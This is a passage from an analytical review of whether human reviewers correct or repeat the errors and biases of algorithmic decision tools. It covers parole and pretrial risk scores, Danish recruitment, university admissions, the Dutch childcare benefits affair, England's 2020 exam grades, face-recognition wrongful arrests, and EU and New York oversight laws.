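Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which shows the reviewer how biased the model is. They asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners based on the COMPAS data. Each person decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how far the model supposedly favoured one ethnic group and which facts contributed to this. The recommendations were right half the time and the charts were made up, so neither could help anyone decide correctly.

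The gaps between black and white prisoners were smallest with the chart, and Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations make people fairer. But participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. They measured each person's gap without regard to its direction, and a gap measured that way shrinks as the number of cases rises, even for someone with no bias at all. A person who tossed a coin for *n* black and *n* white prisoners would have an expected gap in denial rates of

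(2*n*)! / (*n*!)² / 4ⁿ

which can be compared with the gaps that the researchers observed:

| | Cases per person | Observed gap between black and white prisoners | Expected gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Chance alone could therefore account for the whole improvement on this measure. Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers of cases had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, but the match in the table is too close to ignore. Repeating the experiment with the same number of cases in each condition would settle the question.

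The chart had little effect on other measures. Participants agreed with 57 per cent of recommendations with the chart and 59 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Denials of parole were correct more often with the chart, but overall accuracy was about 60 per cent in every condition. Participants also found the system harder to use with the chart.

### Warnings, incentives and deciding first

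Warnings seem to work only if they help people recognise the problem in the case they are deciding. Knowing that the generic model took account of gender and nationality made no difference to how often the European professionals followed it. By contrast, in an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), cited by Wilson and colleagues, people relied less on advice that favoured German or Turkish candidates when they noticed the bias. The people who noticed may have been more careful to begin with, so pointing out the bias might not have the same effect on everyone else.

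Making people personally responsible for their decisions might also encourage them to check the advice. Beck and colleagues did not test this directly, but they offered a bonus of 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of participants, which did not improve accuracy. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best. Money also can't help someone who doesn't understand the rules for counting emissions, and it is a poor substitute for the responsibility of a caseworker, who may have to explain a wrong decision to a claimant or a court.

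A more promising approach is to have people make up their own minds before they see the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that showing a recommendation first increased reliance on it, while letting people form a view and then compare it with the model's led to more appropriate use and more accurate decisions. A reviewer who has already reached a conclusion can compare it with the advice and look again at the cases where the two disagree. She would still have her own biases, and she might dismiss good advice because it contradicts her. The approach also takes as long as deciding without a model, so an employer with 2,400 applications for one position could use it only for a sample.

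## Field studies of judges, recruiters and admissions staff

Professionals who can overrule a model may correct its mistakes, pass them on or add their own. Most of the field evidence on which of these happens comes from American courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. They often use a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

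Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of the tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine facts about the defendant.

### Pretrial judges

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised field trial of a risk score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the score, called the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomly chosen subset of cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who received it made the recommended decision 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. This was true for men and women and across races.

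The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure influence, because judges might have made many of the same decisions anyway. The trial also could not have detected a small effect. If the cases were split evenly between the two groups and 30 per cent of defendants reoffended, the margin of error for the difference would be about four percentage points.

Kentucky judges often ignored the state's risk assessment tool after risk assessment became mandatory. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent.

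The same reform shows that a recommendation can still change decisions. Kentucky's judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but did not change how risk was calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom there was no recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent.

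The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had already done in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, although a judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low-risk.

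Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges by letting them share blame with the legislature. The study supports this idea better than the surveys do, but Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame, and some judges may simply have thought they should do what the legislature wanted.

Lenient decisions probably rose by more than releases partly because some defendants would have paid money bail and been released anyway.

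### Testing whether an override was right

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. To assess whether the overrides improved decisions, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

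The study relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, 14 per cent of those released by judges who release 80 per cent miss court or face a new arrest, compared with 16 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimate of 18 per cent if the tool released everyone with a low score, including people whom some judges detained.

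Angelova and colleagues repeated the calculation at different cut-offs to get the tool's results at different release rates. They could then compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge would look skilful merely because she released fewer people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10 per cent beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 per cent figure in the published version of the paper.

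The estimates depend on the line continuing in the same direction for defendants whom nearly every judge detained. They also depend on the assumption that judges were trying to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, which is reasonable here because the law did not allow judges to consider anything else. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less than arrests do on where police patrol.

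The better judges seem to have made better use of information the tool lacked. They overrode the tool no more often than the other judges did, and the defendants in those cases did not look different in the tool's data. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay when setting money bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained too many people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been charged with a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, which did not improve results.

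### Who benefits from overrides

Overrides are harder to evaluate in sentencing, where punishment has purposes besides preventing crime. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Judges used the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety did not appear.

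Leniency towards young offenders isn't necessarily a mistake. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy, so a judge can accept the forecast and still give a shorter sentence. The pattern by race is harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for black defendants, and they think judges' bias may be the reason. The association doesn't prove bias, because judges may have known relevant facts that were missing from the data.

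In an earlier draft of the Kentucky study, Albright also found that the recommendation helped white defendants more than black defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges in areas with more black defendants responded less to it. (The abstract and conclusion of the 2025 draft no longer mention this finding.) Such differences between judges can create a racial gap even if each judge treats everyone alike, just as hiring figures pooled across jobs can show a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job.

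### Recruiters at Jobindex

In the courts, most overrides made predictions worse. A Danish study found more favourable results for human review, though it measured gender balance instead of accuracy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 a program has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. Of the 58,765 jobs studied from April 2023 to July 2025, recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 and skipped them for the other 21,695.

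Kaya and Bogers took the share of women with CVs online who were contacted and divided it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were contacted at equal rates. To measure the program alone, they calculated the ratio as if Jobindex had contacted the program's top recommendations without any human choice.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
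| Program alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the program's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found by searching | 0.88 |

The combination of recruiter and program came closest to equal rates. Kaya and Bogers report an advantage of 0.063 over recruiters alone, but their averages of 0.854 and 0.813 differ by only 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches the gap between searches made after checking the list and searches made without it.

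The design is quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers compared groups that were not randomly assigned. Recruiters decided whether to check the list for each job, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed. Their decisions seem to have affected the result. The program's own recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. Recruiters did not choose these candidates, so the gap of about 0.03 probably comes from differences between the jobs. That gap is most of the 0.041 advantage that the combination seemed to have.

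A comparison within the jobs that recruiters checked is more convincing. Kaya and Bogers, who inferred many candidates' gender from first names, found a ratio of 0.71 among the program's top recommendations and 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from its list. The recruiters reduced the disparity, but it is unclear how. The search results hid candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender, so recruiters could not deliberately pick women unless the full CVs contained clues. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the program had learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos.

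A ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean unfair treatment, because the comparison includes everyone with a CV, qualified or not. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, fair recruiters would contact more men. Job type probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since men had the advantage in 74 of 87 job categories, including childcare. But candidates within a category can differ in their qualifications.

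Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire, so the study can't show whether the fairer lists produced better hires. Jobs with more equal lists did not get fewer positive responses from candidates, which is some reassurance. In another hiring study, which Angelova and colleagues cite, managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data, so his co-author could not check the results against the original records.

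### Admissions officers

In the admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues worked with a highly selective American university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random to avoid the problem of self-selection.

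The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, typically about two points apart. If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants would have been admitted more often when the officers happened to see the higher one. About 4.4 per cent were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was not consistently larger when the scores were further apart.

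Applicants with high scores were still admitted far more often than those with low scores. The model was trained to predict officers' decisions and used much of the same information they did, so an observer without the experiment might have mistaken this pattern for officers following the model.

The experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. For applicants with a 4 per cent chance of admission, a one-point increase would raise that chance by about a quarter. A smaller effect could also matter to some applicants without showing up in the results.

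The experiment shows only that the arbitrary choice between two models made little difference to who got in. It does not show that officers corrected the models, because they may have paid little attention to the scores, or used them while ignoring small differences. If both models undervalued the same kind of applicant, the experiment would not reveal whether officers noticed.

### Child-welfare call screeners

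The clearest evidence of people catching a model's errors comes from child-welfare hotlines, where workers decide which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was a wrong estimate of the risk. Lee and colleagues report that this was true even when workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the recommendation.

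Lee and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues of call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. The smaller gap doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate, because the workers may have spared black families needless investigations, missed children in danger, or done some of both.

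### Conditions for useful correction

None of these studies randomly varied working conditions, so they show which conditions accompany good corrections, not which ones cause them. The most consistent of these conditions is access to relevant information the model lacks. The judges who beat the tool seem to have used such information well, and a call screener has the caller's account of what happened. In a study of radiologists that Angelova and colleagues cite, algorithmic predictions improved decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information. Extra information is not enough by itself, though, because the weaker judges had it too and it made their decisions less consistent.

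More time may also help. When Jobindex recruiters worked without recommendations, the ratio of women to men was 0.69 among the CVs they opened and 0.81 among the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention explains the increase, though they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A few still outperformed the tool, so a skilled reviewer can sometimes do well with very little time.

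Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the tool. The university told its officers to treat the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. The call screeners could overrule their scores, sometimes with a supervisor's approval. With the same freedom, most of the judges made worse predictions than the tool, and that freedom may have allowed racial bias into sentencing in Virginia.

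Feedback could help reviewers learn when to use that freedom, but many get skewed feedback. A judge may hear about her mistaken releases but never about her mistaken detentions. Jobindex recruiters get more balanced feedback, since candidates can reply positively or negatively. When recruiters checked the recommendations, their choices became more equal over the 27 months, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to learning. However, the program's top recommendations also became more equal without being retrained, so part of the improvement may have come from changes in who had a CV online.

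Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the relevant facts that the tool leaves out. A court might prefer to let only its best judges overrule the tool, but would have trouble identifying them. Although the researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the tool, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones did.

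## Case reports: institutions that treated a result as fact

Inquiries, court papers and press investigations can trace a single wrong result through an institution, from the people who produced it to the people who acted on it. They often show who had reason to doubt the result and why it went uncorrected for so long.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a state contribution to the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, checks later and reclaims whatever it thinks a parent was not entitled to. For years the office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The office used a discriminatory algorithm, for which the affair is famous, but the algorithm probably selected only a minority of the families.

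*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published by the Dutch data-protection authority in July 2020, describes the model that the benefits office used to score childcare-benefit applications. From 2013 the office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and each application got a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, who could hold back payment and ask for documents but could not see which indicators had produced a score.

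One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, its two values were nine points apart, and the office's director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough by itself to make it high. The right to the benefit depends partly on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

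The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, but press accounts often get this wrong. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) lists dual nationality as a risk factor, and NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that dual nationality affected people's chances of getting the benefit. The office did unlawfully keep records of second nationalities, which still covered 1.4 million people in May 2018.

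Low-income households also came under more suspicion. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports, citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, that 82.3 per cent of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below €20,000. This means the checks fell mostly on people who could least afford a delayed payment. It doesn't prove error, because poorer households get larger benefits and may have more complicated circumstances to report.

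### What the model did and what people did

The score estimated the chance that an application was incorrect, not the chance that a parent was dishonest, but Dutch law and practice treated the two alike. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a House of Representatives committee of inquiry, concluded that officials classed mistakes as fraud and punished them with higher fines. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court also accepted the office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to repay all of it.

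Much of this happened without the model. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the office had reclaimed money from her in 2007 and again from 2011 to 2017, so her troubles began before the model existed. A separate team at the office looked for organised fraud and usually investigated whole childcare agencies. Its members searched records by nationality themselves, and in two investigations they requested the details of every applicant of a particular nationality.

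A rough calculation also suggests that most of the victims came to the office's attention in some way other than through the model. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent caseworkers about 9,000 between 2013 and 2020, when the office stopped using it. Even if each had come from a different, wrongly treated parent, they would be far fewer than the 43,753 parents the government had recognised as victims by the end of 2025. The calculation assumes that the monthly number stayed the same, though the office also said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8.

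The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights looked at all forms of checking together and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be checked as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Removing the model would therefore not have ended the discrimination.

### Denial, exposure and redress

The data-protection authority received a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator in writing that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The director of the benefits office did not concede that this was incorrect or incomplete until April 2019. The nationality indicator had been dropped by then, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

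In 2017, the national ombudsman had already called the tax office's approach disproportionately harsh. Reporting by RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw then led members of parliament to demand answers. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) summarises that reporting. The data-protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a further fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

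The parliamentary committee blamed many others besides the tax authority. It concluded that ministers and members of parliament had made bad laws, that courts had ignored the consequences, and that budgets had given agencies a reason to look for fraud where there was none. It also criticised agencies for sharing unsubstantiated risk scores with each other.

Redress had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Recognised victims get at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The redress agency rejected 14,805 parents in a quick first check and later recognised them as victims, and 8,703 objections were still open at the end of 2025. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen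 grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675. A promised review of the files on children taken from affected families is not going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

The redress operation may itself have relied on a false assumption. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC into parents who got compensation because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without a warning letter. Officials had records showing many of these letters did go out, but their superiors assumed the records were incomplete and blocked their use. NRC's sources said politicians were afraid of seeming to mistreat citizens again.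 The ministry did not explicitly deny that some 20,000 parents were wrongly compensated, but said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The British exam grades of 2020 came from a statistical formula whose structure officials had chosen, not from a machine-learning model. When COVID-19 closed schools, teachers submitted the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked the pupils in each subject, and regulators then adjusted the grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* explains that all four UK nations combined teachers' judgments with the earlier results of current or previous pupils.

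In England the regulator was Ofqual, which published its method on the day A-level results came out. A-levels are the exams that decide most university places. For each school and subject, the share of pupils who would get a given grade or better was in essence

*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *C* is the share who had reached that grade at the school in recent years, *q* is the share that this year's pupils would be expected to reach given their earlier exam results, *p* is the same expectation for the previous pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on file. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's past pupils got an A in chemistry, the expected shares are 14 per cent for this year and 12 per cent for earlier years, and every pupil's results are on file. The school then gets 12 per cent As, or three in a class of 25. The pupil whom the teachers ranked fourth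 gets a B, however good she is.

Percentages like these mean little in a class of four, because one exceptional past pupil can change them a lot. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades alone for entries of about five or fewer, and combined them with the formula's results for entries of up to about 15. This made statistical sense, but teachers' grades were generous and private schools had more small classes. The share of A and A\* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Overall, the formula lowered 39 per cent of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2 per cent.

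Ofqual had tested the formula by using it to predict 2019 grades. Teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks, which made the test easier than the real task. The formula could also reproduce the national distribution of grades, as ministers had asked, and still give many pupils the wrong grade. Nobody sat the exams in 2020, so there were no true results to compare with pupils' grades.

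Outsiders had tried to examine the method beforehand. In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts, but would not let them sign a confidentiality agreement that it thought would stop them from commenting. In July, the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish its model immediately. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reports that the society later blamed the "lack of transparency around the process" for distress to thousands of students.

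The Independent's *A-level exam chaos* quotes Ofqual's defence that the adjustment was needed to stop schools from awarding "implausibly high" marks. On results day, 13 August, Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the grades robust and dependable. Four days later the government and Ofqual gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever these were higher. Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", a phrase the regulator quotes in *Securing public confidence in algorithms*, although the formula had done what its designers intended. The official review found that the regulators had "worked with integrity" but had not fully communicated the limits of their models, Whittaker reports in *watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*.

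### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

A police face-recognition search compares a photograph of a suspect with every face in a database and ranks the most similar. Unless the operator sets a minimum similarity score, the search produces a list whether or not the culprit is in the database. With 10 million photographs and one false match per million comparisons, a search for someone who isn't in the database would still return about ten false matches.

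In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched with a still from the security video, and the results included an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, ranked ninth according to papers from his later lawsuit. The state police warned in capital letters on their report that it was an investigative lead, not a positive identification. A detective then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his family. They detained him for about 30 hours, although he had held the still beside his face to show that he was someone else.

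The contractor's choice provided very little independent confirmation, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing six faces with that video was likely to choose him. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if officers used it alone. His department evidently knew that the list was unreliable, but its procedure for checking the list repeated the same comparison.

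Wrongful arrests have continued with newer facial recognition software. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up, though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States, and found that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it examined had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

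Official tests have found large differences between groups. In 2019 the American standards agency, NIST, tested 189 algorithms on one-to-one comparisons and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. A more recent British test concerned the software that police use to search their national database. The National Physical Laboratory's results, published in December 2025, give the share of searches that returned a false candidate at a low matching threshold:

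| Person searched for | Searches with a false candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A higher threshold greatly reduces the disparity. The *Guardian* reported that British police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 but reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm.

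The main rule changes concern what police may do with a facial recognition match. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024 bars arrests based only on a search result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. A Maryland law in force since October 2024 similarly requires independent evidence. The British government consulted on a new legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026. Williams's case suggests that Detroit's rule on line-ups matters most, since his arrest did not rest on the search alone.

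### How doubts got lost

The people closest to each system knew that its results were uncertain. The Dutch score was meant as a reason to review an application, Ofqual's own tests showed errors, and the Michigan report carried a warning. That uncertainty was lost when the results reached the people who had to act on them. A Dutch caseworker could see that the model had selected a parent but not why, so she had no stated reason that she could examine and reject.

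The person affected then had to disprove the result. Dutch parents had to produce years of receipts to answer a suspicion that nobody had explained. English pupils could not appeal against their teachers' ranking, and their schools could appeal only over errors in data or procedure. Williams could show that his face did not match the suspect's, but the police still did not release him that day.

Admitting a fault would also have meant contradicting earlier assurances. The tax authority had told a regulator that it did not select by nationality, and ministers had publicly vouched for the exam grades. Individual officials may also have wanted to avoid blame, but the records seldom show what they were thinking, and the Dutch budget incentives could have produced the same behaviour.

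The exam grades lasted four days and the Dutch practices lasted years, probably because the pupils could more easily see that the problem was widespread. Hundreds of thousands of them got results on the same morning, and many could compare theirs with a teacher's grade. Dutch parents received separate letters over many years, so each could easily believe that theirs was the only mistake.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. The eight wrongful arrests the *Washington Post* found are a minimum, and nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or how many detectives looked at a list and discarded it. A caseworker who notices a bad score and ignores it also leaves no record for an inquiry to find. Amsterdam's welfare model is a rare documented example of officials stopping a system during a trial, and the public knows about it only because the city opened its files to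 journalists.

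## Legal and audit records: what oversight duties have produced

Lawmakers have tried to prevent failures like these by requiring people to review models' results, making organisations publish bias tests, giving affected people rights to challenge decisions, and applying discrimination law to software. New York City's audit law has the longest record of the newer rules. Legislators postponed or replaced several others before anyone had to comply.

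### Human review under the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official guide to the law, also titled *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit as examples.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, reject that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

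Nobody has had to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that regulators can easily enforce it. One difficulty is that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias but controls only the system's design and instructions. The deployer controls workload, training and time pressure, which also cause automation bias. For example, a provider could print a warning in the manual, but an employer could still give each recruiter 400 CVs a day to review.

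Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to train and support overseers should cover automation bias too. They also argue that providers should have to check whether their measures work, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggested that a warning alone may achieve nothing.

Proving a breach would be harder still. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 30 per cent of a model's errors and a careless one misses 80 per cent. The careless reviewer is less than three times as likely to miss any particular error, so one missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. Re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, including time stamps that might show how long a reviewer spent on each file.

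Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. In an example borrowed from other researchers, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and a system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent limit the provider set for itself. An overseer might reasonably decide that a difference of one person is fair. If she lets the result stand, nobody can tell from the outcome whether she used her judgment or deferred to the system.

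A provider worried about fines could also encourage overseers to reject too many of a system's outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act names only automation bias, not the opposite mistake of wrongly rejecting an output, and so may favour human error over reliance on machines. The people affected might not share that preference. Most of the American judges who overrode a risk score made worse predictions than the score did.

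### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

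Because of the word "solely", a bank could easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve every refusal. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score it had given them. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

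The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Without the Court's interpretation, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA could have denied making a decision, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

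The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants, but the ruling doesn't specify how much a score must influence the decision. Agreement between scores and decisions doesn't show how much influence the scores had, because people may reach the same conclusions on their own, as in the admissions experiment. A court would need to know what the organisation would have decided without the score.

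### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can adopt a tool with known problems because a person has the final say, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

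Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The field evidence only partly supports his first criticism, because child-welfare workers did catch some of a model's errors. His second criticism is more persuasive, because Detroit's police had a procedure for a person to check the software's match, and the check added almost nothing.

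Green can be criticized for holding algorithms to a standard that existing human decisions have never met, since a city that rejects an imperfect model may keep caseworkers who are just as biased. An agency can answer this criticism by testing the model and its overseers against the current process. Amsterdam did roughly that in a pilot, which stopped a model that several years of consultation and paperwork had not stopped. The city didn't follow the other half of Green's plan, because it ran the pilot after its Participation Council had asked it to abandon the project.

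### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

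The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. That second method can miss a large disparity when an employer interviews only the highest scorers:

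| | Men | Women | Women's rate as share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | – |
| Scored above the median | 255 (51%) | 245 (49%) | 96% |
| Among the top 100 and interviewed | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 43% |

The published ratio would be 96 per cent, although men were more than twice as likely to get an interview. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, which can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics. The law doesn't require any comparison by age or disability. It also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 43 per cent and keep using the tool.

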